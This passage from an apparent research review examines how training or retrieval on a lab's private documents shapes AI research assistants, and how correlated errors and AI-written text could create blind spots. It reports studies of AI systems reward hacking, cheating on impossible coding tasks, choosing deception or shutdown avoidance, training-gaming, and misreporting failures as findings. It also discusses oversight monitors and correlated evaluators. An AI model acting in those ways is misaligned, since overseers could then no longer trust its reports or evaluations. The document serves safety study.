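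Documents can also change a model's behavior just by describing that behavior. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack (get a high score by cheating) but contained no demonstrations of it. These documents could make the models reward hack more or less often (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

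Wen et al. and Mule et al. came closer to measuring research judgement, but they trained on pairs of ideas with known winners. That is very different from training a model on a company's discussions and letting it absorb whatever they contain. Li et al. and Wu et al. used material more like those discussions, but they measured values and attitudes rather than research judgement.

A direct test could combine the two approaches by training copies of one model on different labs' documents and giving every copy the same open alignment problem. Judges who don't know which copy wrote which proposal would then compare them. Without a test like this, it's hard to measure how much a lab's files would change what its assistant proposes.

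### Would public text swamp a small private corpus?

The mixture calculation gives one reason to think a lab's files could matter, even though they are small next to the trillions of tokens of public text that frontier models train on. The table below shows the weight an ideal predictor would give to the private source for different shares of private text. The last column is for a prompt with two independent clues, each 50 times more likely in private text, which makes the whole prompt 2,500 times more likely there.

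| Private share of training text | Neutral prompt | One internal clue | Two internal clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 34% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 71% |

Even at 0.1%, the private text would dominate once the prompt was clearly internal. But the table assumes that the model has learned the private text well, which is harder when there is less of it.

Experiments also suggest that a small share of the training text can change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what they read about AI. The standard model chose the misaligned option, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, in 45% of test scenarios. When documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. On scenarios that had no matching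 documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

Documents about badly behaved AI had much less effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the main questions and leaving it unchanged on the others. This suggests that a model doesn't copy behavior just in proportion to how much it reads about it. The effect of the positive documents lasted through later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When both models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model.

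Timing probably matters as much as quantity. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also suggests that documents may have more effect when a model learns them last. In Google's first attempt at late training, the model forgot much of its general coding skill, which is the opposite problem to swamping.

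But if late training has an advantage, training that comes after the private documents could override them, which is a more serious objection than swamping. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions.

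On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original experiment. On more realistic tests of agents, such as whether they cheat on impossible coding tasks, the models' average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents and tried only one kind of document, so other kinds might still have a lasting effect. But the results show that a clear difference on questions close to the training documents can disappear in more realistic tests.

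*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that even a small amount of later training can reverse the effect. The models had to choose ships for a fictional trading company, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximising profit. One model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

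In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally. A lab that interviewed them would have had trouble telling them apart.

When the charter documents showed someone following two rules that never came up in the later examples, the larger model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't trained on the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the rules. A lab's records of what its researchers did, such as which experiments they ran and which code changes they accepted, might therefore shape an assistant more than documents about what researchers ought to do.

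A lab can't assume that its files will be too small to matter, or that their influence will last. Whether it lasts may depend on the final stages of training. Later training could also replace an opinion from an old design document with whatever the lab's current scoring system favours.

### When reading a document does as much as training on it

Retrieval can shift a model's views too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models for their positions on political questions, gave them up to 80,000 words of political writing, and asked again. The shift in their stated positions ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. It was smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%, when the models did their own research on the web. The models' actions also changed, such as which tool they chose to complete a task.

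Arguments had a larger effect than reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted by 54.7%. The models tested were all from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less stable. A research assistant that spends hours reading a lab's old discussions is in a similar position to the models that did the reading, so its views could shift even if nobody is trying to persuade it.

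Wu and colleagues compared reading with training more directly. They described the belief in the prompt instead of training their models on reactions, and sometimes included a few of those reactions as examples. The best prompt for each model produced a shift of 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points, compared with 14 to 24 for training. Prompts also reproduced 14 of the 16 behavioural effects tested. The comparison is slightly biased towards prompting, because some prompts described patterns that the questionnaire measured. Slocum and colleagues also found that a well-written prompt could get a model to use a false fact in related tasks, much as training did.

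Reading a document can change what a model believes and proposes about as much as training on it does, when the document is in the model's context, the task calls for it, and nobody questions it. A lot of everyday research meets these conditions. For instance, if an assistant retrieves a note about a method's failure while planning the next experiment, it will probably leave the method out, whether or not it was trained on the note.

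When challenged in Slocum and colleagues' debates, models trained on a false fact tended to defend it, while models that had only read it in a prompt often abandoned it. A researcher who doubts an assistant's advice may therefore find it easier to change the assistant's answer if the advice came from a retrieved file than if it came from training.

It is also easier to see where a claim came from when the model reads it in the prompt instead of training on it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The ordinary model often went along with them but nearly always mentioned that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, it used the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. This rose to 86% after Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents that discussed 10,000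 other invented facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. The trained model still gave in to pushback more often than models trained directly on the false fact.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted this behaviour for safety tests, but it would be a problem in a research assistant. A lab might train its assistant to use retrieved files without constantly explaining where each claim came from. If this training worked too well, the lab would lose one of the main advantages of retrieval.

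The effects of training also last longer. A document in the prompt normally stops influencing the assistant when the lab clears the prompt, unless the assistant saves it to memory. Wu and colleagues' trained models kept 44% to 88% of the shift when they switched to a different role, such as a standard helpful assistant. Training can also teach a model a habit from thousands of files that never mention it, which retrieval can't do because it only finds what somebody wrote down.

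Mistakes in a lab's documents are harder to fix once an assistant has trained on them. If a team discovers that an old design document is wrong, it can correct the file, and an assistant that looks the file up will read the new version next time. If the assistant has trained on the file, the team will also need to retrain it.

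## Why might everyone inside one lab miss the same mistake?

A mistake in a lab's files is harder to notice when one assistant proposes an experiment, writes the evaluation, analyses the result and reviews the write-up, because an assumption that seems safe at the start will probably still seem safe at the end. Using several assistants may not help much if they all trained on the same files. The lab can then have a blind spot, an error that its people and models are all likely to miss.

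The evidence that everyone inside one lab might miss the same mistake comes from coding experiments, panels of AI judges and argument. None of it tests assistants trained on a lab's safety documents.

### How a flawed honesty test could survive

Suppose a lab measures honesty with 1,000 questions. Staff first ask the model each question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask again while pressuring it to give a false answer. They count the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first. If the model gave no clear answer the first time, they have no belief to compare with, so they score the model as honest on that question. Two years ago, when models nearly always gave clear answers, an engineer wrote in a design document that the test was validated, and staff have repeated this ever since.

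Suppose the lab's current model gives clear neutral answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, and lies about a third of those 900 under pressure. That makes 300 lies, for a score of 70%. A new training method then makes the model vaguer, so it gives clear answers to only 600 questions. It still lies about a third of those, which makes 200 lies, so its score rises to 80% even though it has become more evasive rather than more honest.

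An assistant trained on the lab's files might propose this method because similar ones raised the score before. It's unlikely to suggest checking the test first, since everything it has read treats the test as settled.

The assistant then writes the evaluation. It reuses the lab's scoring code and adds unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the expected output. One test checks that the code counts an unclear answer as honest, and that test passes.

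Coding models make a similar mistake. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests the models wrote independently of the code caught 25% of the faults, but tests they wrote after the faulty code caught only about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't seem to help. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had removed the easiest faults. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

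The score rises by ten points, as the assistant predicted. A careful analyst might notice that the number of unclear answers has also risen, from 100 to 400, but an assistant that expected the method to work has little reason to check.

Models are also bad at spotting errors in their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), they failed to correct 64.5% of such errors on average, though they could correct the same errors when they came from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, failed to correct 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" cut the average failure rate by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so a lot of these errors are easy to fix. But this probably wouldn't fix the honesty test, because the assistant would still be checking against the same documents.

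Finally, a second copy of the assistant reviews the write-up. It may well catch an arithmetic error, but if it checks whether the honesty test is reliable, it will find the design document that describes the test as validated. A human reviewer might find the same document, and the assistant's confident explanation might also sway them.

The lab could make things worse by training against the test. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 during training and kept training until the model passed most of them. Anthropic didn't explicitly describe such a rule, but if a lab followed one, any model it released would pass because training would continue until it did. In the example, the lab would end up selecting for vaguer models.

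### Labs already use related models as reviewers

Claude Opus 4.7 helped assess the alignment of its successor, Opus 4.8. It summarised training transcripts to help Anthropic look for worrying behaviour, and it scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of it was also one of two models that probed Opus 4.8 in automated audits. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that agreement between such similar models may reveal more about the model family than about whether the tests are valid. Anthropic checked whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's, but this check can't detect errors that both models would make regardless of the label.

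An older model, Opus 4.6, helped debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations under time pressure, according to its system card, as cited in *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. Anthropic still runs most of its evaluations in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Related models can still find gaps. Anthropic gave another of its models, Mythos Preview, the nearly finished Opus 4.8 system card and access to internal Slack discussions about it. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation tested for training-gaming, which roughly means behaving well in training for strategic reasons. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, also examined Opus 4.8, though on a smaller set of scenarios.

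### From one bad study to a bad safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that errors like these could lead a lab to release a dangerous model by accident, even if its research agents don't sabotage anything. They imagine a lab using agents to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

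Individual studies could be wrong in ways that reviewers don't notice. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, so training agents to win human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that people tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Many errors are still fairly easy to catch, such as Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is more difficult to check.

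A lab can reach a wrong conclusion when it combines studies, even if each one is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong at once.

A made-up example shows how much a shared mistake can matter. Suppose a lab starts at even odds that its model is scheming, then publishes ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten papers is wrong, and that if it is, the results would look just as reassuring for a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about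 9%, and more papers based on the same theory would never bring it below 9%.

Bowkis and colleagues trace these correlations to agents that share weights, training data and rewards, to human reviewers with the same biases, and to studies that use the same methods and concepts. Training every agent on one private corpus would probably increase the overlap in data and methods.

### How many studies is it really?

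A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much correlation costs. If a lab has *n* studies and the errors in any two of them have correlation *r*, the effective number of independent studies is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray from the truth. Averaging the estimates from *n* independent studies divides the variance of a single estimate by *n*. If the studies' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the lab gets the precision of fewer independent studies. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that this assumes all the studies have errors of similar size.

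Twenty studies with a correlation of 0.3 count as 20/6.7, or about three, independent studies. A hundred count as about 3.3, which is roughly the limit, 1/*r*, for any number of studies. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 would make the original twenty count as 6.9. So a lab with many similar studies would usually gain more from running a different kind of study than another similar one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the expected rate of about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

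In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

It's less clear how much worse models from the same family are at catching each other's mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At 0.53, an assistant and a model from the same family would count as 1.3 independent reviewers. But Kohli found only a small difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different ones.

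These numbers don't apply directly to research. Judges in a panel all answer the same question, while alignment studies can use quite different methods, which should lower the correlation. But training on the same private files could raise it, and none of these papers tested models trained that way. A correlation of 0.3 seems reasonable as an illustration, but it isn't an estimate for any real lab.

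The formula can also miss some kinds of dependence. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated, and that correlations can change suddenly. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated the correlations between mortgage risks using data from years of rising house prices, and those estimates failed when prices fell.

Looking at results together can also reveal problems that are hidden when each is viewed alone. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, each training method had to pass a check that it hadn't significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The ten winning methods all passed, but all ten lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If each change were independent and equally likely to be up or down, all ten would be drops about once in a thousand tries.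 The runs shared the same 200 test prompts, and some shared a model, so they count as fewer than ten independent results, but the pattern still looks more worrying than any single result.

### Why reality might not correct the mistake

Other sciences have blind spots too. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They eventually gave up this idea because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has mostly progressed this way, by building on ideas and finding out which fail, although this works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

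In alignment, the most informative test may be too dangerous to run. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, contrasts this with training an AI to make money. A developer could start with a virtual trading account and move on to a real one, getting more direct feedback at each stage with tolerable risk. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence and adjust its weights after the catastrophe. Researchers have to rely on safer substitutes, such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge whether those substitutes are any good.

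This argument is much stronger for future models than for current ones. If a lab released the evasive model from the example today, users might catch it lying, and the lab could then find the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that problems with evaluating AI's work also affect capabilities research and other sciences, so plenty of people will want to solve them. But Carlsmith adds that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that solutions might come too late for alignment.

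### What could catch it anyway

An all-human team could easily have missed the flaw in the honesty test. Its members would have read the same design document, and outside checks are apparently rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim. The study was a small pilot in which one person classified the papers, but even with its margin of error, the share of papers citing such a check would be below 28%.

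Humans may still be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. However, the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so it didn't count mistakes that most people make. This makes the human panels look better than they should.

Researchers might also trust AI-written studies less because they know that some contain errors. That would limit overconfidence, but it would also lead them to disregard a lot of good work. It wouldn't help much with the honesty test, which people already trusted before they started using the assistant.

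Inside knowledge also has advantages. An assistant trained on the code might identify the rule about unclear answers as an engineer's quick fix, while an outsider might never open that file. The nearest evidence again comes from software. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs when the models could retrieve relevant context, compared with 17.2% for existing human-written tests. This compares AI with humans, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the context.

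The best protection against a shared mistake is a check whose result doesn't depend on what anyone expects, such as whether a program crashes. Some research tasks have much better checks of this kind than others.

| Task | What running code can check | What people or models still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | Whether it runs and reproduces a known result | Whether it's the right experiment |
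| Proving a theorem | Whether each step is valid, if the proof is in a formal language | Whether the theorem's assumptions fit real models |
| Making training faster | Time taken and the final error rate | Very little |
| Reducing a known failure, such as jailbreaks | The score on a hidden benchmark | Whether the benchmark predicts behaviour after release |
| Designing an honesty test | Whether the scoring code follows its specification | Whether the test measures honesty |
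| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | Individual test scores | How much the tests count together |

The honesty test's scoring code would pass its check because it does exactly what its author intended. To find the flaw, someone would need to compare the score with something else, as Chen and colleagues did in their study. In their deception experiments, agents tried to improve scores on the MASK benchmark, and the researchers then tested the results on DeceptionBench, a separate benchmark the agents never saw. A second honesty test that scored vague answers differently might have shown no improvement.

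Chen and colleagues also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. In the imaginary lab, about ten of 25 randomly chosen neutral answers from the new model would be vague, and someone reading them might well ask why the test counts those as honest.

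## What happens when assistants learn from documents that assistants wrote?

In the honesty test example, an engineer wrote the design document that misled everyone. As agents do more of a lab's writing, a misleading document becomes more likely to come from another agent.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that could easily start this process. In the study, models attempted some of the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much a model can write) too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models being tested could do.

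Epoch's staff caught the mistake because they were grading the work. If the same mistake happened inside a lab and nobody noticed, the agent's code could go into the shared repository with the low budget in it, along with a test that expects some runs to come back empty. A summary of the finding could go into the project notes.

A month later, another agent runs a similar experiment. It copies the budget because that looks like the standard setting, gets a similar number of blank answers, and cites the first result as confirmation. A reviewer who wonders about the blanks will then find two reports and a passing test in which blanks count as normal. The lab may train its next model on all of this material.

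Nobody appears to have published a study that follows an error around this loop inside a frontier lab. The case for worrying about it rests on one analysis of public documents, experiments on parts of the loop, and some mathematical models.

### How an agent's habits could become the standard

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, call this loop "codebase saturation". They applied safety methods from industries like aviation and nuclear power to a generic frontier lab with an internal coding agent. One of these methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, splits a system into activities and traces how the output of each affects the others, in order to find accidents that can happen while every part is working normally.

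In their version, the agent writes code and an explanation of it, a developer submits both, and the code enters the codebase after passing review and automated checks. The agent then reads that codebase before its next task. With each cycle, the agent supplies a bit more of the tests and documentation, and its work shapes a bit more of what reviewers consider normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch it may have the same bias.

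Carlucci and colleagues didn't observe this. They reconstructed the lab from public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work, not necessarily how they do. They also used a language model to help suggest patterns. They threw out two early patterns, one of which was unrealistic given the security controls they had assumed, so the patterns they kept got at least some scrutiny. But only the labs have the data to check whether codebase saturation is real, or how fast it happens.

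Carlucci and colleagues also describe rationale-anchored review. Reviewers receive an agent's code together with its explanation, and once they have read the explanation, they tend to check whether the code does what the agent intended instead of questioning the intention. In the token budget example, the reviewer would probably confirm that 22% of the runs failed. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect careful reviewers as well as rushed ones.

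An independent warning might arrive too late. OpenAI's automated monitor reviews nearly all of the company's internal coding sessions, but only about 30 minutes after they finish, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. A reviewer may already have approved the code by then.

A randomised experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, described in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, is better evidence that this sort of anchoring is real. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four methodological choices, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options and told the agent to argue for it, without telling the analysts.

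The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The effect on their final recommendations was smaller, apparently because those depended more on the numbers.

Both options in this experiment were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. It is more worrying that 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer they wrote afterwards, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% said that the arguments had come from AI. So a document with a person's name on it may not contain an independent human view, and an assistant that later trains on it can't easily detect this.

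### A simple model of drift

A small model helps to show when this loop would be a serious problem. Say that people at a lab write a mistaken assumption into 4% of their documents. AI writes a share *a* of each new batch of documents, and it repeats the assumption at *g* times the rate in the current batch. If *b* is the share of current documents that contain the assumption, then:

*b*(next) = (1 − *a*) × 4% + *a* × *g* × *b*

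The first part is what people add and the second is what AI passes on. The numbers are purely illustrative, and *g* in particular is a guess. If *a* × *g* is below 1, the share eventually settles at:

(1 − *a*) × 4% / (1 − *a* × *g*)

If *a* is 75%, roughly the share of code that AI writes or drafts at Google, the mistake settles at 2.5% of documents when *g* is 0.8, 4% when *g* is 1, and 10% when *g* is 1.2.

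| AI's share of new documents | *g* = 0.8 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3% | 4% | 5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 4% | No limit below 100% |

More AI writing leaves the files cleaner than people alone would have made them if assistants correct the assumption slightly more often than they spread it, but the same increase makes them much worse if assistants spread it slightly more often than they correct it.

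When *a* × *g* is 1 or more, AI passes on at least as much of the mistake as it found and people add more, so in the model the mistake keeps spreading until saturation. With a 90% AI share and *g* at 1.2, over half of the documents would contain the mistake after 24 batches. A real lab would probably notice before then, which would lower *g*.

The slower cases may be harder to notice. With a 75% AI share and *g* at 1.2, the rate rises from 4% to 4.6% after one batch and takes seven batches to pass 7%. A team that looked for drift a month after adopting a new assistant could easily conclude there was none.

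The model underestimates how common the mistake becomes, for at least two reasons. It holds the human rate at 4%, but the analysts in the farm experiment got many of their arguments from the agent. It also assumes that only people introduce the mistake, but GPT-6 Astra made its token budget error on its own. If AI added the mistake to an extra 1% of its own documents, the long-run rate with a 75% AI share and *g* at 1 would be 7% instead of 4%.

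### What makes a mistake spread or die out

Running the code is one of the better ways to lower *g*. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers a study in which 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks researching subjects including interpretability and exchanging scripts and critiques. When agents reviewed only a paper's text, they often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in experimental code. When agents ran the code and data, they caught flaws that the text-only reviews had missed. The agents also routinely retracted their own mistaken claims before publication, so *g* could well be below 1 for errors of this kind.

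But a test lowers *g* only if it can fail when the assumption is wrong. The hypothetical test that expects some blank answers would pass while the token budget was wrong and fail once somebody fixed it. The earlier finding that models write weaker tests after seeing faulty code is a reason to expect tests like this.

Exaggerated write-ups could raise *g*. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise" about its ability to automate this work. If a lab's notes describe a weak result as a strong one, later assistants may be more likely to repeat it.

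Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, could also raise *g*. An assistant often chooses which of several notes or pieces of code to build on, and a second copy may review its work. If both favour text that resembles their own, AI-written mistakes are more likely to be built on and to pass review.

An assistant that favoured its own notes over a colleague's would do the most damage where people's work is better than the model's, because it could easily end up building on the weaker notes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

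The evidence on whether models favour their own output is mixed. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two separate AI judges had rated about equally good. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model chose its own answer, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

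Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. The tasks were everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, so it's hard to know how much of this applies to research notes.

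Models can also favour their own wrong answers because they don't recognise the errors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this, and measured self-preference almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed it. With a lab's files, the assistant repeats the mistake either way, so the explanation may matter mainly for choosing a remedy. A more capable reviewer would help when a model can't recognise its errors, but not necessarily when it has a real self-preference.

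A lab's files contain text from several generations of models, so it also matters whether models favour only their own output or their whole family's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked medical answers from their own exact model higher than other judges did, and a strong preference remained when the judges could see which model had written each answer. That study didn't compare the rankings with physicians' judgements, so some of the favoured answers may have been better. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family.

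If self-preference is mostly limited to text from the same exact model, a new assistant won't favor its predecessors' notes much. Self-preference would still be a problem in the months between upgrades, when copies of one model write, review and build on each other's work.

### Why model collapse is probably the wrong worry

Some earlier research suggested that learning from AI text would make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced text about jackrabbits.

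Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose 1% of the documents a model learns from mention an unusual idea, and the model then writes 100 documents, each with the same 1% chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them will. If none do, a model trained only on those 100 documents can't learn the idea from them. In a lab, the unusual idea could be a minority view about why an alignment method works.

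But Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old data with new data at each step, and the damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all of the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. This prevented collapse in models of text, molecules and images.

They also worked out why in a simple case, linear regression. When each generation's data replace the previous data, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the nth generation adds 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the error from a single generation.

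Later work has complicated both sides. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues found, again in a regression setting, that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues found that filtering synthetic data with a verifier, even an imperfect one, can prevent model collapse.

Labs normally keep their old code and documents, so they are closer to the accumulating case, and off-topic output such as text about jackrabbits would be easy to spot anyway. However, accumulation protects much less against a shared assumption than against random error. In the drift model, if the lab keeps every batch and AI repeats the assumption at *g* times its rate across all the files, the long-run rate is the same as when old batches are discarded. With a 75% AI share and *g* at 1.2, the rate still approaches 10%,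 but it reaches only about 6% after 100 batches, which gives the lab more time to find the mistake.

### Drifting back to the assistant's own prior

An assistant can pass on a lab's mistakes. When assistants learn from documents that assistants wrote, they could also gradually replace what the lab knows with what they would have guessed anyway.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. It proves that if every learner has the same prior, updates it by Bayes' rule, and adopts a belief at random in proportion to its updated probability, the learners' beliefs eventually reflect the prior, whatever evidence the first learner saw.

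Take the sceptical assistant from earlier, which gives an alignment method a 20% chance of working. A first version sees excellent experimental results, becomes certain that the method works, and writes a short note for its successor. Such a note is positive 80% of the time if its author believes in the method and 20% of the time if not.

The successor starts again from 20%. A positive note raises that to 50%, and a negative one lowers it to about 6%. Its chance of ending up believing in the method is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 41%. If each version writes a note for the next in the same way, the chance falls to 26%, then to 21%, and is back to 20% by the fourth handover. Every assistant in the chain reasoned correctly from what it read, but the excellent results had almost no lasting effect.

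The outcome can be worse if assistants always adopt the likelier belief. If a believer were only three times as likely as a non-believer to write a positive note, such a note would raise the successor's estimate to 43%. That is still below half, so the successor would reject the method however positive the note was.

People behave in a similar way. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn how two quantities were related, then used each person's answers to teach the next. Most of these chains of learners ended with a straight upward line, even when the first person had learned a quite different relationship.

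Real labs have a big advantage over these chains because their assistants can go back to the original experiment logs or rerun the experiment. The chains' result is most worrying for knowledge that survives only in summaries, such as an engineer's sense of which results were fragile.

The 936 agents' studies may hint at the same effect. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small open-weight models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. According to Times Higher Education, 20% of their studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers. A shared prior would produce this clustering, but so would a shortage of computing power, since studies of small models need less of it.

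If this effect is strong, an assistant's general training could matter more in the long run than the lab's files. The lab's more unusual ideas, good or bad, would be the most likely to fade, because they are the ones its assistants are least likely to come up with again.

### Are people still writing things down?

In the drift model, people's own documents are the only source of text that doesn't depend on what AI wrote before. OpenAI's staff may be writing less of one kind, questions to colleagues. The company reports that posts have fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and that, as far as it knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by humans. It also reports that attendance has fallen this year at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them.

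The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the support channels as having gone quiet, a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI's. The decline in their use could still affect what later assistants learn. When a colleague explains in a channel why a training run keeps crashing, other people and future models can read the explanation later, but if an agent fixes the crash in a private session, there may be no human explanation to read.

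The loss of these questions doesn't show that people are contributing less knowledge. Many of the questions were probably repetitive, and the team that dropped its office hours did so to work on other improvements to its systems. People also still correct agents during many longer tasks, so session logs may now contain some of what they used to write in help channels. A lab that keeps those logs and trains on them might even capture more human judgement than before. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025, and experimental results are new evidence no matter who writes the code.

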